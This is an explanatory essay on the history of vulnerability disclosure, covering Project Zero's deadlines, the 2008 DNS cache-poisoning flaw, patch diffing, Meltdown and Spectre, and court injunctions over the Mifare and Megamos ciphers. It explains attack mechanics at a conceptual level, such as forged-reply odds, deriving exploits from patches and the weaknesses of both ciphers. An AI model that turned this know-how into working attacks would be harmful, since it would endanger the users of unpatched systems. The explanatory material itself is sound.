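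CERT/CC had meanwhile stopped waiting indefinitely and now published flaws after 45 days, but it told paying subscribers immediately, which Schneier disliked. Microsoft and five security companies formed their own group in November 2001. Scott Blake, whose company belonged to it, set out its principles in SC Media: finders should work with the software maker before announcing anything, nobody should ever publish exploits, and technical details should stay secret for 30 days after the patch. Under the last rule, eEye would have released its details of the IIS flaw on 18 July, one day before the fast version of Code Red actually struck. The worm would presumably have come later too, but judging by that summer, many machines would still have been unpatched.

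In February 2002 Steve Christey, of the research organisation MITRE, and Chris Wysopal, who had written under the name Weld Pond, submitted a draft called *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Under the draft, software makers were to acknowledge a report within seven days and try to fix the flaw within 30. Finders were to allow more time if the maker was acting in good faith, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC could help if the two disagreed. Members objected that the task force dealt with how machines communicate and should not regulate how people behave, and the pair withdrew the draft within weeks. A group of software and security companies published similar guidelines the following year.

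The word "responsible" caused resentment because it implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. The dispute intensified in June 2010, when Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it, after failing to get Microsoft to commit to fixing it within 60 days. The next month Google's security team complained that software makers were using the term "responsible" to delay fixes indefinitely. In the same week Microsoft renamed its policy "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The new name lasted, but it did not settle what should happen when one side stops coordinating.

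International standards did not set a number of days either. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers how a maker should investigate and repair a flaw, and ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers how it should receive reports and publish advisories. They are useful for a company that has never received a report and does not know who should handle one.

### What the economists measured

By then researchers had tried to measure the two quantities on which Schneier's graph depends. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang combined records from CERT/CC and from Bugtraq's host to see how publication affected the speed of patches. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet issued a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than companies selling closed software. The researchers could not choose at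 random which flaws were published, and people may publish sooner when a flaw looks easy to fix, so publication may not explain all of the difference. Still, the effect is large, and it matches what Schneier and Weld Pond had described from experience.

The evidence on the harms of disclosure is less clear. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, decoy computers that record the attacks made on them, to compare attacks on flaws that were secret, published without a patch, or published with one. Flaws with a patch drew the most attacks on average. Attacks fell when a maker patched a flaw that was already public, but when it patched an unpublished flaw, they spiked and then gradually declined, presumably because the patch revealed the flaw. Together with the earlier finding that full disclosure makes attacks spread faster and further, these results suggest that disclosure does lead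 to more attacks, but that a maker cannot avoid them by patching quietly.

In a separate theoretical paper, Arora, Telang and Xu modeled how a disclosure deadline affects patching. Without a deadline, a software maker that bears only part of its users' losses always patches later than would be best for everyone. A threat to publish the flaw makes it patch sooner. But if the deadline is too short, the maker misses it and users face a public flaw with no fix. The best deadline therefore falls somewhere between immediate publication and never publishing, though the model doesn't show that it is 90 days.

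All this effort makes sense if finding and fixing flaws leaves fewer for attackers, which Eric Rescorla doubted. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, he examined how often people had found flaws in several widely used programs as the programs aged. If flaws were running out, discoveries should have become rarer, but his data could not rule out a constant rate. The analyst Pete Lindstrom put the same thought more bluntly in *When to Shed Light* (Fisher, 2003). If a program has a practically endless supply of flaws, removing a handful changes nothing, while announcing them does harm. And if attackers would rarely have found the same flaws themselves, the researcher has mostly created work for administrators and given criminals ideas.

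The researcher David Litchfield told Fisher that the easy flaws were gone and that finding new ones was considerably harder than a year before. Ozment later found better evidence for this in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are unusually strict about security. The rate at which people found flaws in it was falling, and there was strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently found the same ones. This answers Rescorla for one carefully maintained system, but flaws may never become harder to find in a product that gains a million lines of new code every year.

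### Ninety days

In July 2014, Google started Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used products. It told makers that it would publish a flaw after 90 days even if they had not fixed it, and that it could publish sooner once a fix was out. According to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's researchers had let makers choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came.

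In January 2015 the team held to its deadline and published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled monthly patch, and Microsoft complained loudly. From 13 February that year, the team gave makers up to 14 more days if they promised a fix within that time.

By 29 July 2025 the team had counted 2,131 flaws under the deadline and published 95 of them without a patch, so makers had fixed 95.5 percent in time, including fixes made in the extra fortnight. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since makers could ask for the fortnight, they fixed 1,629 (84.5 percent) within 90 days and another 238 in the fortnight. That leaves 204 flaws from before the change, of which makers failed to fix 35 within 90 days. The share that missed the original deadline was therefore about 17 percent in the early months and about 15 percent in the ten years afterwards, so the extra fortnight does not seem to have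 made makers slower.

The figures also don't show what would have happened without a deadline, although the old six-month delays are a strong contrast. Google Project Zero reports that one maker became 40 percent faster at fixing flaws in the same product over seven years, and that another doubled the frequency of its updates. It also acknowledges that some makers prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline. Some of the gain may therefore have come from makers taking longer to handle other people's reports.

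The team answered concerns about the 95 unpatched flaws by arguing that a typical report covered only one link in the chain of exploits an attacker needs, and that anyone able to build the rest could usually manage without the report. This was plausible for most of those years because turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skilled labour.

Project Zero kept the 90-day deadline but repeatedly changed the rules around it. In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days even when a fix came early, according to IT Pro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. In 2021 it switched to "90+30", under which it published details 30 days after any fix that met the deadline, to give users time to install it. In July 2025 it began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without technical details.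 Willis (2025) explained that many flaws were in components such as chip drivers, which other companies build into their own products. Those companies often did not know that a fix was coming or that they had to pass it on. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings because the announcements put more pressure on makers but might also cause panic.

On 13 November 2026 the team announced that it would phase out the 90-day period. Under its new rule, "Full X", it publishes details a fixed number of days after the report, regardless of when the patch arrives (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The period is 90 days for now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The table shows when details become public, counting from the day of the report.

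| Patch released | 90+30 (2021 to 2026) | Full 90 (now) | Full 30 (from 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 85 | Day 115 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 |

For now, the new rule is better for makers that patch quickly. If a maker issues a patch on day 10, its users have 80 days to install it before publication, instead of the previous 30. If the patch comes on day 85, they have only five days. By 2028, most makers in the team's records would have to work far faster to have a patch ready before publication.

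Natalie Silvanovich's reasons are about AI. Language models help attackers find flaws, so somebody else is more likely to know already about the one Google is reporting. The models also work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that she thinks defenders should assume an exploit exists as soon as the patch does. If so, the 30 days of quiet after a patch protected nobody and gave users a false sense of secrecy. Her own team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. That bears on Rescorla's old question, because it shows that twelve years of searching by some of the best researchers in the field had come nowhere near exhausting the supply of flaws. But his case against looking relied on attackers seldom finding the same flaws as researchers, and that assumption is much less safe when both sides use similar tools.

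Makers told the team that moving straight to a short deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while companies were still improving their processes. They also feared that they would have to fix the flaws Google reported before worse ones, or that some companies would decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Silvanovich therefore phased the change in. Shepherd (2026) pointed out in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that the shorter deadlines will also apply to open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

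Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still allows exceptions where a delay would prevent very widespread harm, and the team has made five in 12 years. The longest gave manufacturers 216 days to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in processors, which are hard to replace.

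## The 2008 DNS flaw and embargoes among many companies

A deadline works best when one company can fix its own product. But some flaws are in a design that many companies' products share, and everyone who has to write a patch must first be told the secret. In 2008 the American researcher Dan Kaminsky found such a flaw in the Domain Name System. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) calls the effort to fix it the first attempt at coordinated disclosure among so many parties.

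### How a forged answer gets in

The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates website names into the numeric addresses that computers use to find one another. When someone types the name of their bank's website, their computer requests the address from a name server, usually run by their internet provider. If the server doesn't have the address, it queries other servers, then stores the answer for anything from a few seconds to a few days and sends it to every customer whose computer requests it in that time.

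An attacker who gets a false number into that store can send all those customers to a copy of the bank's site. This is called cache poisoning, and CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) described it as "not a new concept". The attacker has to reply to the name server before the real server does, and the forged reply has to carry the same 16-bit number as the question. A single forgery has a 1 in 65,536 (2^16) chance of matching. If the real answer arrives first, the name server stores it, and the attacker has to wait until it expires to try again.

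Kaminsky was looking for a faster way to deliver video when he found that he could avoid the wait. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) explains that an attacker could make the name server look up one made-up name after another in the same domain. The server had no stored answer for any of them, so each name started a new race, and winning one race was enough to take over the whole domain. Some of Kaminsky's test attacks took ten seconds. Email and the certificates that identify banking websites also relied on DNS, so the damage would have gone well beyond fake web pages.

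The makers responded by having name servers randomise a second number, the port each question is sent from. The reply has to come back to the same port. Most name servers chose a port when they started and kept using it. If the server picks a new port at random for every question, the attacker has to guess up to 16 more bits, and the odds of a correct guess can fall to 1 in 2^32, or roughly 1 in 4 billion.

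Suppose an attacker can send 100 forged answers per try before the real one arrives. Before the patch, each try has a 100 in 65,536 chance of success, or about 1 in 655. After the patch, the chance is about 1 in 43 million. The table gives the average time to success, first for an attacker who must wait a day between tries and then for one who uses Kaminsky's method to make 50 tries a second.

| | One try a day | 50 tries a second |
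|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 655 days | 13 seconds |
| After the patch | About 118,000 years | About 10 days |

In practice fewer ports are available, about 2^14 according to Faber (2008) in *Responsible Disclosure*, a case study for CERT/CC. That would cut the ten days to two and a half. The patch was therefore a stopgap, but an operator has a fair chance of noticing a flood of forgeries that lasts for days.

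Much of this was already known. Bellovin (2008), in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, reminded network operators that Paul Vixie had described the basic attack in 1995, in a section titled "What We Cannot Fix". Clegg (2008), in *CERT VU#800113 Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, reported that some DNS programs, including djbdns and PowerDNS, were not vulnerable in 2008. The embargo had to protect only the way of getting unlimited tries.

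### Fourteen weeks, then thirteen days

Kaminsky called Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the problem in about 20 seconds and asked him never to repeat it over an unsecured mobile phone. On 31 March, engineers from companies including Microsoft and Cisco met US government experts at Microsoft's campus near Seattle. Some had flown there without knowing what the flaw was.

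CERT/CC then contacted about 150 vendors. According to Faber, it first sent a survey that gave no details of the flaw, to find out which vendors had written their own DNS software. A second message contained the technical details and the timetable.

The group agreed to release all the patches on the same day, 8 July, because patch diffing meant that the first company to publish would have endangered everyone else's customers. The group also chose a repair that revealed little about the attack. Random ports make every kind of forged answer harder, so the patch showed that the problem was guessing, which specialists had known for years, but not how Kaminsky got so many guesses.

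When Kaminsky announced the patches, he asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days and said he would explain everything at the Black Hat conference on 6 August. Many people resented this, because administrators had to decide whether to patch a system their whole organisation depended on without being able to judge the danger for themselves. The patch also did not work properly with some firewalls. Thomas Ptacek, of the company Matasano Security, wrote publicly that he doubted there was "really any meat" to the announcement. Kaminsky won over Ptacek and another sceptic by telling them the details in confidence.

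The announcement also led researchers to try to work out the flaw themselves. Pieter de Boer did so in 51 hours, according to Dark Reading's *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*, but the public didn't hear about this until August. On 21 July Halvar Flake, a German researcher who thought public speculation would help people understand the danger, posted his own guess. He had read some basic material, including the German Wikipedia entry on DNS, and said he was probably wrong.

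He was more or less right. Matasano had a full explanation ready on its blog and accidentally published it 13 days after the patches. The company soon took it down, but copies had already spread. Working exploit code came out on 23 July. The timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, lists news of a poisoned AT&T name server a week later. The attackers were showing AT&T's customers a fake Google page full of advertisements, and the people affected included the author of the first published exploit.

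In *The DNS Vulnerability*, Schneier was surprised that the secret had lasted even that long when so many people knew it. He was sure it had reached criminals before the public leak. Faber's notes on underground chat rooms are weak evidence against this. The reaction he recorded on 8 July was "haha nice", and the first details he lists are links to the leaked explanation, posted on 22 July. But someone with a valuable attack might not have shared it in a chat room.

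### How much patching the delay bought

Faber also measured how quickly people patched. When he began, a few days after the release, 70 percent of the home users' machines in his data were vulnerable. That share fell to 47 percent after the first weekend but improved little the following week. Of the servers he observed, 62 percent were vulnerable at the start. That share fell by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 points a week afterwards, reaching 25 percent after a month.

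At those rates, about half the servers were still vulnerable on the day of the leak, and about 30 percent would still have been vulnerable on 6 August. So the accident left roughly a fifth of the servers exposed to public exploit code when they would otherwise have been patched in time. Kaminsky gave similar figures in August, saying that 70 percent of Fortune 500 companies had patched but 30 to 40 percent of the internet's name servers had not.

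Secrecy mattered more in the 14 weeks before the patches than in the 13 days after them. If the details had come out in April, users of the affected software would have had no patch against an attack that took seconds. Faber found no reason to think the long private phase had added more than minimal risk.

His figures also count against Flake's case for open speculation. If the details had frightened people into patching, servers should have been patched faster after 21 July, but Faber describes the rate as steady. But the measurements come from a limited set of networks, and many administrators may have needed those weeks for testing regardless of what they had read.

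The good result depended on Kaminsky's connections. Nobody is in charge of the internet as a whole, and someone who found the flaw but did not know Vixie might not have got all those companies into one room.

### What a patch gives away

The makers of DNS software were right to worry about patch diffing. Companies usually ship programs as machine code, which is hard for people to read, but software tools can compare the old and new versions and pick out what changed. Many flaws exist because a program accepts input it should refuse, and the usual repair is to add a check. The location of the new check shows where the flaw was, and the condition it tests shows which inputs can still exploit unpatched copies.

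Suppose a program reads a number, adds 2 and sets aside that much memory. It can count to about 4.3 billion before starting again from zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. If someone sends it a number close to that limit, it sets aside almost no memory for a great deal of data. The patch adds one line that rejects the input unless the sum is larger than the original number. Anyone who finds that line knows to try very large numbers on the old version.

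In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a computer could do much of the work of turning a patch into an exploit unaided. Their software compared a program before and after the patch, found the new checks and calculated an input that would fail one of them. They tried it on five Microsoft programs and got an exploit for each. Including the comparison, the fastest took 28 seconds and the slowest a little over six minutes. They knew of no public exploit for three of the five flaws.

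Windows Update took about 24 hours to reach 80 percent of the computers that checked for a patch. An attacker who received the patch in the first few minutes could therefore have attacked most of the other computers before they could install it.

Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the results were not working exploits, because turning a patch into a usable attack takes many steps and the software automated only one. The objection is partly fair, since several of the generated inputs at first only crashed or froze the program, and taking control meant repeating the attack until the computer's memory happened to be arranged the right way. But one could read protected files without modification. The method also worked only on patches that added checks, so it would probably have been no use on the DNS patch.

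Brumley and colleagues suggested sending out encrypted patches and broadcasting the short key once most computers had a copy. The patch itself would be under embargo until then, and everyone could install it at the same moment. However, computers that were switched off would miss the key, and users might be attacked while holding a patch they could not yet install. The experiment is out of date now that AI models can find a flaw from much less than a patch, as the PHP embargo of 2026 showed.

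### Meltdown and Spectre

The makers of DNS software could prepare their repair in private. In 2017 a group of companies had to fix flaws in the processors of most of the world's computers, and part of the repair had to go into Linux, an operating system whose developers work in public.

A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in a small, fast memory. Meltdown and Spectre are attacks that use those traces to work out data the attacker isn't allowed to see, such as another user's passwords. They are most dangerous in cloud computing, where several customers share one machine. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told a US Senate committee on behalf of CERT/CC that most of these flaws would need newly designed chips to fix completely.

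Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero told Intel, AMD and ARM about them on 1 June 2017. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018.

Others soon found the same flaws. When three researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria reported Meltdown to Intel, the company replied that they were the fourth to report this class of attack within months, according to a Wired article quoted by Gruber (2018). Paul Kocher, another of the finders, called it "a crazy coincidence". For the Graz team it was only partly chance, because the companies' work on a repair had led them to the flaw. Members of the university had earlier written a change to Linux called KAISER to protect against a milder attack. Taipei Times (2018) reported that the team became suspicious when engineers from large companies worked so hard to get KAISER into Linux, and concluded that the companies must be hurrying to fix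 a much bigger problem in secret.

Anyone could follow the same clues. On 20 December, Corbet (2017) wrote in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* that the change looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". It slowed computers by an estimated 5 percent, and developers would normally have argued about such a change for years. Six days later an AMD engineer, Lendacky (2017), in *[PATCH] x86/cpu, x86/pti*, publicly proposed switching it off for AMD's processors. His explanation, that these processors did not allow certain "speculative references" to protected memory, pointed towards the actual flaw.

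On New Year's Day, a blogger who claimed no great interest in security assembled the evidence in *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018), on the blog python sweetness. Comments had been removed from the code, the main documentation was missing, and employees of Intel, Amazon and Google were being copied on the messages. Some of the best clues came from the attempt to hide the reason for the change. The blogger correctly inferred an embargoed hardware flaw that threatened cloud companies, but guessed wrong about how it worked. The companies disclosed the flaw on 3 January, six days earlier than planned.

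### Who heard and who did not

Many people who had to deal with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws learned of them late or from the news. Linux Today's *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown Spectre Response* (2018) reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of Linux, complained that some Linux developers had heard only rumours by 25 October. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) describes a conference panel at which a developer of the free operating system FreeBSD said his project had received about eleven days' notice, around Christmas. Small cloud providers got no notice, although they bought a lot of Intel's hardware. Jessie Frazelle, a Microsoft engineer, called the group that was told early an "exclusive club" with unclear rules for membership. Corbet, who chaired the panel, said that advance warning gives the largest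 providers a commercial advantage.

Members of the House of Representatives also asked why the companies had left out hospitals, manufacturers and energy firms, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018). Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) describes senators' objections that Intel had reportedly told customers in China before telling the US government. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018), Senator John Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the government before publication, and that no company had asked CERT/CC for help.

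Kees Cook, a Google engineer who had known in advance, defended the embargo on the panel. He argued that it had lasted six months and ended six days early, whereas a leak in July would have left everyone without fixes for months. He thought the real problem was the choice of whom to notify. That seems right, but the choice is hard to separate from the embargo itself, because the companies kept the list short to make the secret last.

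The short list may have made the repairs worse. One early Meltdown patch for Windows 7 let any user read protected memory and take complete control of the computer. Other updates stopped some AMD machines from starting. Manion blamed both the problem's complexity and the lack of notice, so more testers might not have caught every mistake. But Linux developers had to prepare the Spectre repairs in private, because any mention of speculative execution would have given the secret away. Corbet said those patches were in poor shape when the embargo broke.

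Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer on the panel, thought government spies had probably learned of the flaws as soon as the companies did, by watching the companies' communication channels. If so, the secrecy mainly kept defenders out, and it would have been better to let everyone work on the repair. Nobody has shown that this happened. *Meltdown and Spectre*, the finders' site, answered the question of whether anyone had used the attacks with "We don't know." Huang's argument also leaves out less capable attackers, such as whoever put advertisements on the fake Google page in the AT&T attack, which came a week after other people had published the code.

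Manion wanted companies to tell more people about a flaw before publication but keep it secret for less time. He thought those who can write the fix should hear first, followed by the companies that build on their products and, in rare cases, the operators of essential services shortly before publication. He accepted that telling each additional party makes a leak more likely. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told, and of none by the US government's own response teams.

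He had no simple answer about which governments should be told in advance, since some might exploit a flaw instead of helping to fix it. Microsoft already ran a programme that gave qualifying governments five days' notice of a disclosure. News of Meltdown came out six days before the planned date, so even those governments would have heard too late.

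## Court orders against publication: the Mifare card and the Megamos car key

The companies that kept the DNS and Meltdown flaws secret had agreed to do so. A finder who has made no such promise can publish unless a court forbids it. One company in 2008 and another in 2013 asked European courts to forbid publication. Each case concerned a secret cipher used in millions of chips, the kind of secret Kerckhoffs had warned armies not to rely on. The researchers Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult worked on both ciphers. Both courts applied the same article of the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Dutch court refused to block publication and the English court agreed to.

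### The cipher in the Mifare card

The Mifare Classic is a plastic card with a chip that a reader can query by radio from a few centimetres away. NXP, formerly Philips Semiconductors, made the chip for the Dutch public transport card. Computable's *Krakers ov-chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008) reported that passes to government buildings also used it. BBC News (2008) reported "many millions" of cards in use, and a common estimate was about 200 million. The card and the reader use a cipher, which NXP kept secret, to prove to each other that they hold the same key.

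Nohl, Evans and Plötz (2008), in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, described how they recovered the cipher from the chip itself. They dissolved the plastic, polished the chip away layer by layer and photographed each layer under a microscope. A chip contains thousands of copies of a few dozen tiny circuits, so software could identify each type. The team then traced the wiring in the part that looked like a cipher. The work cost far less than people had expected. A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen instead mostly studied the messages exchanged by cards and readers, using a home-made device that cost about €40.

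The cipher was weak even for its time. Its key has 48 bits, which allows about 281 trillion keys, and a machine that tests a billion a second can try them all in just over three days. The design also has the same flaw as the master-keyed lock. Securing's *Mifare Classic cards security* explains that the cipher computes its output from 20 of the 48 bits in its register. All 20 are in odd-numbered positions, so an attacker can work on the odd and even halves largely separately, and each half has fewer than 17 million possible settings. The Radboud group could recover a key in under a second after one or two exchanges with a genuine reader, and could then copy the card.

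### The ruling in Arnhem

The Radboud group told NXP and the Dutch government what it had found, and the university made the break public in March 2008. The group planned to publish the details at a conference in Spain in October, which gave NXP about seven months. NXP sued in July, and the court barred the researchers from speaking while it considered the case. An NXP director said the company wanted to prevent large-scale cloning of the chip before it had time to add protection, according to DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008). Some customers would need months to change their systems, and others would need years.

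On 18 July the court refused NXP's request. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* sets out the reasoning. Article 10 of the convention protects freedom of expression, and anyone who wants to restrict it must convincingly show a pressing social need. The judge found that the university had acted with due care, and that publication would tell people about serious defects and help them take precautions. The judge also held that the damage NXP feared would come from the sale of a defective chip, not from an article about it.

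That last argument shows who was to blame, but most of the people at risk had not designed the chip. A transport company could lose fares, and an office could lose its computers. A better reason for refusing the order was that it would have kept very little secret. Nohl's team was due to present its own analysis in California 13 days after the ruling. A reader's comment under CITP Blog's *Transit Card Maker Sues Dutch University to Block Paper* suggests that WikiLeaks had already posted, and then removed, another paper on the card. Schneier told the BBC that people should assume organised crime knew about the attack and would sell it. He had no proof, but assuming otherwise would have been risky for anyone guarding a building with these cards.

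### A chip in the car key

An immobiliser prevents a car's engine from starting unless the right key is present. A coil near the ignition sends a number by radio to a small chip in the plastic part of the key. If the chip's answer is correct, the car lets fuel into the engine. The European Union has required immobilisers in new cars since 1995. Many used a chip called Megamos Crypto, including those in many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo models. Its Swiss maker, EM Microelectronic, claimed to have sold over 100 million immobiliser chips, though not all were Megamos Crypto.

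Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, wrote that police had told them about car thefts that no one could explain. The researchers found three ways to work out the secret key stored in a car key's chip. One exploited the design of the cipher, which has a 96-bit secret key but an internal state of only about 56 bits. The other two were quicker and exploited careless setup. Some makers had left the chip's memory unlocked, which allowed an attack in half an hour, and some had chosen secret keys so predictable that a laptop could find them in minutes.

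The researchers wanted to print the whole cipher to explain its design flaw. Volkswagen objected, and much of the case depended on where the researchers had got the cipher. They had used Tango Programmer, a €1,000 device that a Bulgarian company sold for making replacement car keys, and had got through several layers of protection in its software to reach the cipher. The court heard that recovering the cipher from the silicon, as Nohl's team had done with Mifare, would have cost about €50,000.

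They had told EM in November 2012, nine months before the conference in Washington where they planned to publish. Volkswagen learned of the paper only in May 2013 and went to the High Court in London. On 25 June Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, a temporary order that applies until a full trial.

A lawyer's blog post, *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), explains the judge's reasons. An earlier English case allowed people to take apart a product they had bought, even to extract encrypted information. But the judge thought the origins of Tango Programmer were "murky". Its maker might have obtained the cipher improperly, and the researchers had made little effort to find out. He concluded that Volkswagen, or Thales, which had devised the cipher, would probably win at trial for breach of confidence. English law generally required him to reach that conclusion before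 he could stop a publication.

He then weighed academic freedom against car theft. IOL's *VW blocks academics' car hack paper* quotes him saying that "there is another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He thought the researchers would lose little, since they could still announce that they had worked out the cipher and found a weakness in it. A comment under CITP Blog's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013) quotes more of the judgment. EM and Delphi, a car-parts supplier, had met the researchers that June and asked them to remove one item, Definition 3.8, but they refused. The judge called the researchers' talk of responsible disclosure a self-justification.

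This was harsh on the researchers, who had given nine months' notice and kept to their planned date, as coordinated disclosure allows. But they had given that notice to the chip's maker. The carmakers, who would have to change the cars, heard much later. Ed Felten, the Princeton computer scientist who wrote the CITP post, suspected that Volkswagen mainly feared embarrassment. The judge had considered that possibility and said he would have refused the order if he had believed it.

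### What the two years bought

The paper came out in August 2015, after the researchers and Volkswagen agreed to cut one sentence, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015). In the published version, the cut is at Definition 3.8, which would describe the function that produces the cipher's output but contains only a statement that the researchers left it out on purpose. EM and Delphi had wanted an item with the same number removed in June 2013. Unless the numbering had changed, the researchers accepted in 2015 the cut they had refused two years earlier, and the lawsuit had delayed the rest of the paper.

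The order bound the people it named. In August 2013, Verdult gave a talk that left out the technical core of the work. Verdult and colleagues also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the paper, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so they could later prove what they had written. The paper does not seem to have leaked.

There was a reasonable case for keeping the paper secret. The researchers themselves said that once the workings of such a cipher become public, somebody often publishes an attack within weeks. They also stressed that tools like Tango Programmer could add a new key to a car but could not work out the secret in an existing key. A thief who owned such a tool therefore had the cipher but not the attack, and could have learned something from the paper.

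It is much less clear that thieves needed it. *Volkswagen spent years hiding this huge security flaw* (Matthews, 2015) quoted a Bloomberg report that "keyless" theft made up 42 percent of vehicle thefts in London. The police said BMWs and Range Rovers were particularly at risk. The figure covers several kinds of electronic attack, which suggests that thieves had other ways into a car, as they had other ways into a safe in Hobbs's day. It does not show whether anyone was using the Megamos flaw.

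The delay also did very little to get the cars repaired. Fixing the design flaw required new keys and new immobiliser hardware, so a software update was not enough. Volkswagen said that current models such as the Golf and Passat used a different cipher, but it offered no help to owners of older cars. If the affected cars last 15 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 13 percent of them would have gone off the road during the two-year delay, and the rest would have been as easy to steal in 2015 as in 2013.

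Meanwhile, owners went without advice they could have used. Anyone with a suitable radio reader can block the half-hour attack by changing a setting in the key's chip, according to the paper. Few drivers have such a reader, but garages could have made the change for them. Buyers might also have asked for a better chip, which the researchers estimated would cost at most a dollar more. The researchers understood that measures had been taken against the two setup weaknesses, but EM had known about those weaknesses since 2012, so the injunction probably did little to bring the measures about.

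When researchers later found other weaknesses in Volkswagen's cars, some details stayed out of their paper without a two-year lawsuit. They told the company in late 2015 about weaknesses in the remote controls that unlock its cars, and published the following August, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Millions of Volkswagens Can Be Unlocked by Hackers*. In a statement printed in IBTimes UK's *Volkswagen security vulnerability leaves 100 million cars wide open*, Volkswagen said the researchers had agreed to omit details that skilled criminals could use.

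### Orders that came too late

The Megamos order arrived seven weeks before the conference. In two American cases, the information was already out when the court acted.

In July 2005 Michael Lynn, who worked for Internet Security Systems, was due to speak at the Black Hat conference about Cisco's routers, the machines that direct traffic across the internet. Lynn had found a way to run his own commands on a router, when many engineers believed that an attacker could at worst crash one. Cisco had fixed the particular flaw he used in April, but his technique could work with future flaws too. Cisco and Lynn's employer decided to cancel the talk, and workers tore his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. The companies sued the same day, and the next day he agreed to a permanent court order not to repeat it. Copies of the slides soon appeared on the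 internet, and lawyers tried to get them removed from one website after another.

Three years later, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a talk at the DEF CON conference on the tickets and Mifare Classic cards used by Boston's transit system. The transit authority sued two days before the talk, and on Saturday 9 August 2008 a federal judge ordered the students not to reveal anything that would help people get round the fare system. They cancelled the talk, but the organisers had already given attendees a disc containing the slides. The authority had also attached the students' confidential report, which was more detailed than the slides, to its lawsuit, so anyone could read it in the court's public files. Ten days after the order, another judge let it lapse because he doubted that the computer-crime law the authority relied on covered giving a talk.

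| Case | How the finders got the information | What was already available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mifare, 2008 | Their own study of cards and readers | Parts of another team's analysis | Order refused |
| Cisco, 2005 | Taking apart Cisco's software | The talk, given the day before | Permanent order, by agreement |
| Boston, 2008 | Their own study of tickets and cards | Slides on disc, and soon a report in court files | Order lapsed after ten days |
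| Megamos, 2013 | Software of doubtful origin | The software, for €1,000 | Paper delayed for two years |

The English judge gave great weight to how the Megamos researchers got the cipher. That is a sensible way to decide whether somebody has misused a secret, but a poor way to judge the danger of publishing it, because a thief could use the cipher equally well whether it came from Bulgarian software or a laboratory. If the researchers had spent the €50,000, the law on reverse engineering would probably have been on their side, and the same millions of cars would have gone without the court's protection.

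Courts can also silence only the people they can reach. The English order covered the three researchers, their universities and anyone who helped them, but not people who already owned Tango Programmer. An order against the Radboud group would not have stopped Nohl's team. Lawsuits also attract attention. The public judgment in the Megamos case revealed that the cipher had a weakness and named a product that contained the cipher. Similar hints led other researchers to the DNS flaw in 2008.

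### Legal protection in 2026

A maker can often block publication by threatening to sue, without getting a court order. In 2001 the American recording industry threatened to sue Felten and his colleagues over a paper on copy protection for music discs. The researchers withdrew it from one conference, went to court for the right to publish, and presented it at another conference later that year. Researchers without a university or a lawyer behind them may give up.

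Researchers may also face criminal charges. Lawfare says that anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act often fail to distinguish clearly between an attack and honest research. It quotes an anonymous researcher who emailed people to warn them about a security incident and then encountered police carrying machine guns. The public list *Security Research Threats* includes the case of four computer science students in Malta who reported flaws in a timetabling app, gave its maker a 90-day deadline and asked about a reward. Police arrested students and strip-searched them.

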